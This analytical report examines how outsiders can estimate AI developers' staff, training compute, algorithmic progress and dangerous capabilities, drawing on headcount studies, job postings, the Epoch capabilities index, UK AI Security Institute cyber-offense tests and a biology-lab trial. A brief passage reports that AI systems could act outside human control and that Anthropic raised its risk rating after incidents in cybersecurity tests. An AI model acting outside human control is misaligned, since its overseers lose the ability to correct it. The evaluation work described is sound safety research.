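Anthropic's S-1 filing gives the firmest headcount for any leading developer. The company's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI's headcount is less well supported. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* cited two unnamed people who said the company had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

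| Developer | Date | Number | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | All employees |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | 5,300 | All employees |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 4,500 | All employees, from unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | 150 | Research and engineering authors of one paper |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | Nearly 300 | Research and engineering authors of one paper |

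The table can't show how DeepSeek compares with the American companies, whose totals include lawyers and salespeople. Even two headcounts can be hard to compare. For Google, Epoch AI counts only Google DeepMind staff, so it leaves out other Google employees who do support work that OpenAI's own staff do.

Analysts can use professional profiles to distinguish researchers from other staff. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracked hundreds of companies, used LinkedIn profiles that a data firm had sorted into 1,000 standard jobs. It counted people as "AI workers" if they had a data science or technical research role and a relevant degree. But many people have no profile, and those who do may describe their jobs inaccurately. China and Russia block LinkedIn, and ETO's *Private-Sector AI Indicators* advises "extreme caution" with the figures for any company outside the United States.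 The workforce data also ends in late 2024, when Anthropic was less than a fifth of its current size.

### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, credits hundreds of people by name in its papers, so outsiders can study its staff in unusual detail. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, collected 223 names from the company's first five papers. They call the 31 people who worked on all five papers the Key Team.

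Zegart and Johnston looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research publications, and found profiles for 211 people. Each profile lists a person's papers, citations and institutions by year. They arranged the institutions by date to reconstruct careers, such as a start in China, a year in the United States and a return to China.

The profiles of 201 authors listed institutions. Of these authors, 111 (55%) had only been at Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had been at an American one at some point. Most of the 49 had spent one year in the United States. Nine had spent five years or more there, and only three of those were still at American institutions.

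In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same authors that covers seven papers and 356 people. Of the 271 people whose institutions were known, 145 (53.5%) had only been at Chinese institutions, almost the same share as before. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China.

Both studies support the claim that DeepSeek relied heavily on people trained in China, but the 53.5% is uncertain because the institutions of 85 people were unknown. The share would be 65% if all 85 had spent their careers in China and 41% if none had. In the 2025 study, the people without known institutions had published very little and were probably junior, so the true share may be closer to 65%.

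The studies are much weaker evidence of how many Chinese researchers return from the United States. The Hoover Institution concludes that American institutions "train researchers who leave", but its sample consists of people who worked on a Chinese company's papers. A researcher who moved to California and stayed would usually work for another employer and so be missing from the sample. To measure the rate of return, an analyst would have to start with everyone who trained in the United States and see where they went.

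### Mistaken identities

OpenAlex assigns papers to people automatically, and many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. Zhao and Chen (2025) checked its records for 900 Chinese scholars in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* and found that 87 had more than one author record and 72 had none. Some records also combined several people. The one for "zhang, zhiguo" contained three unrelated sets of institutions, probably because it combined three people. In May 2026, Augustyn reported a similar case on OpenAlex's forum in *Significant errors in author information* (2026), where a record for Miaosen Pang seemed to include the work of a biomedical researcher.

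The DeepSeek data has several signs of the same problem. Four authors had no recorded link to China, although they had worked on a Chinese company's papers. The American institutions in the data include Pfizer, Amgen, a cancer center and a children's hospital. They also include ORCID, which issues researcher identifiers, and Creative Commons, which issues copyright licenses. Those two names appear on many papers, so software could easily mistake them for an author's employer. Some of the medical links could be real, since hospitals employ AI researchers, but together they look suspicious.

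Even the record for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is doubtful. Zegart and Johnston list him among the researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. According to College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study*, he earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University in China. He might also have worked in America, but it seems more likely that papers by someone else with the same name were attributed to him.

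The Key Team's records also seem to have changed between the two studies. Anyone on all seven papers must also have been on the first five, and the Key Team had 31 members both times, so it should consist of the same people. Yet the 2025 data showed 14 members with careers entirely in China, and the 2026 data showed only 10. Members are unlikely to have begun working abroad while they were contributing to DeepSeek's papers. More likely, OpenAlex changed their records, or a stricter rule for including people changed who was on the team.

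These errors bias the count of entirely Chinese-trained authors in both directions. Mixing two people's papers adds countries and citations to a career, which makes the count too low. OpenAlex also misses anyone who took a degree abroad without publishing a paper there, which makes it too high. The long American careers are the most doubtful, because there are so few of them that two or three mistaken identities would change the result.

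An analyst can check many of these cases by hand. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* says that matches between papers and institutions are more than 98% precise for most academic institutions but less reliable for companies. It advises users to read the affiliation printed on the paper before relying on a match. Doing this for the 31 members of the Key Team would take perhaps a few days, and the analyst could compare the results with published biographies.

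### What citations and author lists measure

Zegart and Johnston use citation counts to argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had suggested. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, and the median member of its Key Team had 501. OpenAI's report on its o1 model lists 265 authors, with a median of 338 citations. The Key Team's median is higher than OpenAI's, but the Key Team is a selected group, while the OpenAI figure covers every listed author. When all authors are included for both companies, OpenAI's median is higher.

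Citation counts also rise after a researcher's work succeeds. The median count for DeepSeek's authors rose to 681 in the update, partly because other researchers had cited DeepSeek's own papers so often. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the staff became much more skilled in a year. Citations are also a poor measure of the skill of engineers, who may be essential to a large training run but publish little.

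The roles listed in DeepSeek's papers are more useful. The V3 paper, from December 2024, has 197 authors, of whom 150 worked in research and engineering, 30 labeled data, and 17 worked in business or compliance. The V4 report, from April 2026, credits nearly 300 research and engineering staff, so this group seems to have doubled in 16 months. The later number is probably somewhat higher than the current staff, because the list also shows that several people had left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026).

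An author list shows only who received credit for work the company chose to publish. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people in business, compliance, data labeling and design without counting them as authors, and 40 of them were listed as authors on later papers. A team working on an unpublished model would not appear. If a researcher disappears from the lists, an outsider can't tell whether that person has resigned, moved to a secret project or not worked on the latest paper. Author lists can give a rough minimum for the number of people who have worked on a developer's models, but they can't rule out another team whose work is unpublished.

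### What job postings reveal

Companies that publish little research still have to advertise for staff. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analyzed the jobs leading developers were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

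A company with 1,000 researchers that needs few more will advertise few research jobs, while a new sales office has to hire for every position. Companies can also recruit well-known researchers directly, without advertising. So the 7% share of research jobs in OpenAI's advertisements doesn't show that only 7% of its staff were researchers, or that research there was shrinking.

The number of openings is also a poor forecast of hiring. OpenAI had 21 openings for chip design, 3% of its total according to Denain and Hutcheson, which implies about 700 openings. But it reportedly planned to add 3,500 people by the end of the year. To do that, it would have to hire about five people per listing on average or keep posting new listings. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing might lead to ten hires or none.

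Job postings are better evidence of what a company is starting to do. The chip openings confirm that OpenAI was designing its own processors. Anthropic had no such openings, but it was hiring people to supervise outside data center builders and to build simulated environments for training models on long tasks. xAI had 27 openings related to human-produced training data, work that other developers often outsource. Filling those jobs would raise xAI's headcount without adding researchers.

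Epoch's daily archive of the jobs advertised by OpenAI and Anthropic lets analysts see when a new kind of job first appeared, even after the company has deleted the advertisement. But they can't tell from the archive whether the company filled the job or canceled it.

### How many researchers there are in the world

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates how many people a treaty on AI research might have to monitor. The estimates range from thousands, which covers technical staff at the leading AI companies, to tens of millions, which includes every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

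Most of that range comes from disagreement about whom to count, so better data would not narrow it much. The low end, a few thousand, already looks a little dated. Anthropic and OpenAI together have about 10,000 employees in all roles, so a few thousand could be right for researchers at the leading companies but is probably too low for all their technical staff.

People outside those companies can also contribute to frontier AI. Scher cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. A handful of people could therefore do such work without appearing in any company's headcount or needing a noticeable data center. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, though, so a small group would often need a bigger developer to test its idea at that scale.

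### When AI does part of the research

A headcount becomes harder to interpret once software does some of the staff's work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also reported that about 30,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out multi-step tasks) were running at once.

If Claude's 26% of the work took no human time, the same staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much research as before. The real gain would be smaller because people still supervise the work. Other figures from Anthropic suggest a far larger effect. The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and Claude wrote 90% of contributions to the company's code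 in September.

The smaller number is probably the better guide to research capacity. Code is only one part of research, and an engineer with an AI system may produce a lot of code that a person would not have thought worth writing. The number of agents, almost six for every employee, is even less informative because an agent might spend a minute on a trivial test or a day on a difficult problem.

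All these figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads. The company also has a financial reason to emphasize automation while it is selling shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan. The figures may be accurate, but an outsider can't check them without the underlying records.

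Even accurate figures would not show how much faster research is going. The agents should help a great deal if a shortage of people to write and test code was holding research back. They would help less if the shortage was of chips for experiments, and they would use some of those chips themselves. Scher notes that the public evidence doesn't establish how far computing power limits frontier research.

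Anthropic's staff grew 5.6-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Its research capacity may have grown less than that if much of the hiring was in sales, or more if AI does some of the research. An inventory should therefore list employees and AI labor separately, with a much wider interval for AI labor, and not add the two together.

AI labor also makes secret projects harder to find. As Scher points out, AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. A project that used them in place of most of its staff would need fewer job advertisements and have fewer employees who might talk about it, though it would still need chips.

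## Judging what models a given stock of compute and staff could produce

An analyst who knows how many chips a developer has can calculate the largest training run those chips would allow. It is much harder to predict how good the resulting model would be, because developers who use similar amounts of compute can produce very different models.

### Estimating the size of a training run

Analysts estimate training compute from either the hardware or the model. The hardware method needs the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran:

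Training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, large training runs usually reach 30% to 50% of the chips' rated speed. A developer that ran 100,000 H100e for 90 days at 40% utilization would perform about 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁶

This assumes 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which many developers use for training, so the same chips might perform only 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An analyst who doesn't know the number format could be wrong by a factor of two even with a correct chip count.

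The other method counts the arithmetic that the model itself requires:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, or about six in total. Epoch estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

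Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Its main phase of training processed roughly 15 trillion tokens and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who counted all 671 billion parameters would get a figure 18 times too high.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because that avoids guessing hardware utilization. But companies with closed models seldom publish parameter or token counts, so analysts have to use weaker evidence. For example, Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch used that figure to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

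Epoch also estimates training compute from a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. These estimates can't be used as evidence of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

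Epoch's database gives each model one of three confidence ratings. The true value has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. These margins of error are much larger than the factor of 1.4 for a data center's power.

### The largest published estimates

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its predecessor, Grok 3, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶. The example of 100,000 H100e running for 90 days would use slightly more compute than either with 8-bit arithmetic, and less than either with 16-bit.

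Evidence for other companies' models is weaker. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It rated only nine of its estimates "high-precision" and gave no estimate for eight models, including OpenAI's o3. From benchmark scores, it estimated that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the blogger tmychow wrote in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which would be about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times Epoch's estimate.

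No research organization appears to have published a training compute estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch reports that the compute of the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic could have completed a run of that size in 90 days with about 210,000 H100e, less than a fifth of what it probably had at the end of 2025. The guess is therefore feasible, but so are much larger and much smaller numbers.

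### From training compute to benchmark scores

The most useful public measure of what training produces is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. One benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, because weak models get nearly everything wrong and strong ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They estimated the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks together:

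Score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability exceeds difficulty. The method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both. The ECI rescales the results so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

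A single number hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models tended to do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, but several did worse on a benchmark that uses images. The index also leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Still, it reflects more than test scores, since it explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

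To find out how much compute matters, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same algorithms and data to train models of several sizes. They fitted this equation:

Capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The number k represents the benefit of more compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. The average value of k means that ten times the compute adds about 9 points on the ECI's scale, with a range of about 7 to 11 across the three families.

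The best models gained about 13 points a year, so misjudging a developer's training compute by a factor of 3 would shift the predicted score by about 4 points, or four months of progress at the frontier. Differences in algorithms and methods can matter far more, as the table shows. The table's figures come from Epoch AI's list of large models and ECI data, except the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, which is calculated above.

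| Model | Released | Training FLOP | ECI, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.5 (115.9–128.8) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 127.7 (114.7–131.0) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 129.3 (119.8–131.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 (135.2–141.2) |
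| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 (134.5–140.6) |

The equation fits some pairs of models well. Grok 3 used 12 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which should add about 10 points, and it scored 11 points higher. But Grok 3 also used about 140 times as much as DeepSeek-R1, which should add about 20 points, and the two scored almost the same. An analyst who knew only the training compute could easily be wrong by 10 or 20 points.

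A developer's staff would affect b, the quality of its algorithms, but headcount seems to be a poor guide to b. DeepSeek credited only about 150 research and engineering authors on the paper describing V3, the base model for R1. xAI had far more compute than DeepSeek. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people speculate that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had.

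### Why a bigger fleet may not produce a better model

Developers don't devote all their chips to one run. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, about 20 times the published estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

A more realistic estimate accounts for OpenAI's other uses of compute. Its fleet averaged roughly a million H100e during 2025, based on the midpoint between its estimated sizes at the start and end of the year. At 40% utilization, those chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. If final training runs took 5% of that, as in the earlier example, they would total about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, shared among all the models OpenAI finished that year. The 5% is uncertain, but even at 10%, each model would get much less compute than the size of the fleet suggests.

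A company can release a better model after a smaller training run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* concludes that OpenAI put more effort into post-training, the work that follows the main phase of learning from text. Post-training gave better returns for the money, but OpenAI couldn't quickly expand it to the scale of GPT-4.5's whole training run. Doing more of it on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would also have taken too much time and too much compute for experiments.

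GPT-5 scores almost 13 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI. With unchanged methods, OpenAI would have needed about 25 times as much training compute for that improvement, or between 15 and 90 times, depending on which Llama family sets the value of k. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, and the size of OpenAI's compute fleet was a better sign of its progress than the size of the final training run.

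Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers use it to make "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this method was worth as much as a tenfold increase in compute for the main phase of training.

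OpenAI released the small reasoning model o3-mini in January 2025 and the much larger GPT-4.5 a month later. Epoch thinks o3-mini used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, at most a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4.5. Yet o3-mini scored 141.0 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.2. The scores' intervals overlap, but GPT-4.5 should have been well ahead if capability depended only on training compute.

Reasoning models need more compute per answer, so their scores depend partly on how long the tester lets them run. Epoch's index, for instance, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the amount of "thinking" it was allowed. A developer may therefore have a model that does well on a difficult test but too few chips to run it that way for millions of people.

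A developer can also save compute by training its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to have millions of exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If the accusation is true, those companies benefited from Anthropic's training compute as well as their own, and an inventory of their chips would not show this.

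The accusation alone doesn't show how much better their models became. But distillation can distort the relation between compute and capability, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out when they compared the two. They could exclude only models they knew were distilled, and a company that copied a competitor's answers without permission would probably not say so.

### How fast training gets cheaper

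Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. The most widely quoted rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of 230 models. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or about 20,000-fold over nine years.

Ho and colleagues estimated a faster fall, about sixfold a year. They used the value of k from the Llama models to work out how much of each frontier model's capability came from compute. The rest went into b, which rose by about 0.3 a year on their original scale. With k at 0.168, the yearly saving is:

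e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama families give savings by a factor of 5 and 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 (no saving) to 50. All three families come from one company and have only four models each. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

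Small differences in the yearly rate have a large effect after two years. The table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. It also gives the time 1,000 H100e would need for the run at 40% utilization.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time on 1,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 weeks |
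| 16-fold | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 days |

All four rates are within Ho and colleagues' range. Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 H100e. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, a single attempt would take such a site months. If it falls 16-fold a year, the site could make several attempts in a month. An analyst who reports only one of these results overstates how much is known.

Gundlach and colleagues question whether progress happens at a steady yearly rate. They trained small language models with and without a range of common improvements, and found that together the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. The exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as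 much to reach a higher level.

If that trend continued up to the scale of 2023 models, the switch would have saved a factor of 352. A later improvement in how developers balance model size against training data would have saved another factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

These findings suggest that some of the apparent yearly progress came from bigger budgets. Suppose developers make no new discoveries but keep training larger transformers. Their algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but wouldn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A small developer that waited two years with the same chips would gain nothing from this kind of progress.

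The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The experiments also leave out better training data, reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. Even with the extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues can explain a gain of only about 3,400-fold, whereas they put the earlier study's figure at 22,000-fold. They make a good case against applying one yearly rate to every developer, but they don't establish how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is falling now.

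GPT-4.5 offers some evidence that algorithms have improved slowly outside reasoning models. It scored 11 points higher than GPT-4, which was two years older. If tmychow is right that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute, the extra compute alone would explain about 9 of those points, leaving only 2 for two years of better algorithms. This evidence is weak because both scores have wide intervals, but it suggests that much of the recent progress at the frontier came from reasoning, which saves training compute partly by using more compute for each answer.

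### What small developers can invent

A small developer might try to close the gap by inventing better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s. For each of 36 innovations, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper and recorded the researchers' hardware. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

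Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A small chip count in an inventory is therefore poor evidence that a group can't contribute important ideas.

Barnett's figures omit failed experiments and later tests of whether an idea still works in larger models, so the researchers used more compute than he counted. But they might have managed with less if they had needed to. He also looked only at innovations for the main phase of training, and only in models with published methods, which excludes reinforcement learning and whatever the leading companies keep secret.

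Small groups may also find it harder to compete over time. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That would still be a small fraction of a frontier developer's fleet, but far beyond the means of most university groups.

The transformer took very little compute to invent but a great deal to benefit from fully, which shows how Barnett's results fit with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Its inventors used one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together had less than a tenth the speed of a single H100. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's benefits grew more with scale than those of any other innovation.

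A small developer might not recognize an algorithmic discovery that helps only at large scale, because it can look unimpressive in a small test. Large developers can run bigger tests and adopt whatever small groups publish. Better algorithms have probably helped large developers more than small ones, but they don't guarantee that a small developer stays behind.

### What small developers can download

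Companies release some models as "open weights", meaning anyone can download the parameters and run or modify the model. A group's capability is therefore at least that of the best open-weight model it can run.

Open-weight models have usually been months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek-R1 came out one month after OpenAI's o1, the first closed model to score higher than R1 on the ECI. Alibaba's best open model of July 2025 scored 145.3, which OpenAI's o3 had passed three months earlier. By mid-December 2025, however, no open model in Epoch's data had matched o3, so the lag had grown to at least eight months. The best closed model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was almost 9 points ahead.

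Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were further behind. *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models of this size lagged the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. In 2026, larger open models seemed to be catching up again. According to Axios, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, placed alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a ranking by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and cost about a fifth as much to run.

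These estimates of the lag could be too short, because developers can tune their models to do well on familiar benchmarks. The estimates also compare release dates, and a company may have a better model for months before releasing it. A large developer's private lead over a group that relies on downloaded models is therefore probably longer than the lag measured from public scores.

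## Judging whether civilian AI work amounts to a dangerous capability

A developer that can train one of the world's best models does not necessarily have a dangerous capability. "Dangerous capability" can mean that the developer has the resources to build a hazardous model, that it already has one, that people can use the model without safeguards, or that someone intends to use it for harm. An analyst who confuses these meanings can mistake a large data center for evidence of a weapons program.

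### Resources, model, access and intent

| Question | Public evidence that bears on it | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Could the developer build a hazardous model? | Satellite images, chip sales, accounts, staff records | What the resources are for |
| Does it have one? | Tests of released models; the developer's own test results | Unreleased models |
| Can people use it without safeguards? | Published weights; attempts to get around safeguards; access rules | Use inside the developer; stolen copies |
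| Does anyone intend to use it for harm? | Insiders' testimony; records of misuse; unexplained purchases | Most plans and motives |

Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block such requests.

The four conditions can occur separately. Someone with few chips can download a model they could not have trained. A company can have a hazardous model that it built for ordinary commercial reasons and doesn't want anyone to misuse, as seems to be the case at the leading American developers.

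An AI system could act outside human control without anyone intending it, so even perfect knowledge of a developer's intentions would not reveal that risk. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behavior from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

### Similar general ability, different hazards

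The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has directly measured one kind of hazard, cyber capability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with the best closed models.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually required more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which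 was almost seven months older.

AISI concludes that open models are 4 to 7 months behind in cyber capability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. That range slightly understates V4-Pro's lag. In the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the strongest model of its time at cyberattacks, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on that test. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated both open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

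The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these tests, so a short lag in cyberattacks is not evidence of a short lag in biology.

The general ranking put GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but GLM-5.2 was weaker at cyberattacks. AISI counts GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has observed, and GLM-5.2 performed like the models before that jump. Another Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, later overtook GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers still found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks.

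Developers can create such a gap deliberately. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable 5 with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 with weaker ones. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the smaller Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, slightly above Fable 5's 161. Yet Opus 5 couldn't combine many software exploits in one attack as Mythos 5 could, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on cyber tasks. The gap didn't last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reports that the new model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document.

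Tencent seems to have gone further with its Hy4 model. Inc. Russia reports that the company limited the model's biology skills and, during training, removed its ability to carry out cyberattacks, although Hy4 ranked second in China for general performance. An outsider would have to test Hy4 to find out how well this worked.

In biology, even a small model can be relevant to hazards. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two models trained on genetic data, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked and killed *E. coli*. Bacteriophages don't infect people, so the experiment isn't evidence that these models could design a weapon, but it shows that an inventory limited to the largest training runs can leave out the models that matter most in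 biology.

### A test in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners do practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

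Participants had five tasks, three of which represented the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants these tasks, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks. With so few successes, the trial could also have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the improvement.

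Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of people without it. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6.

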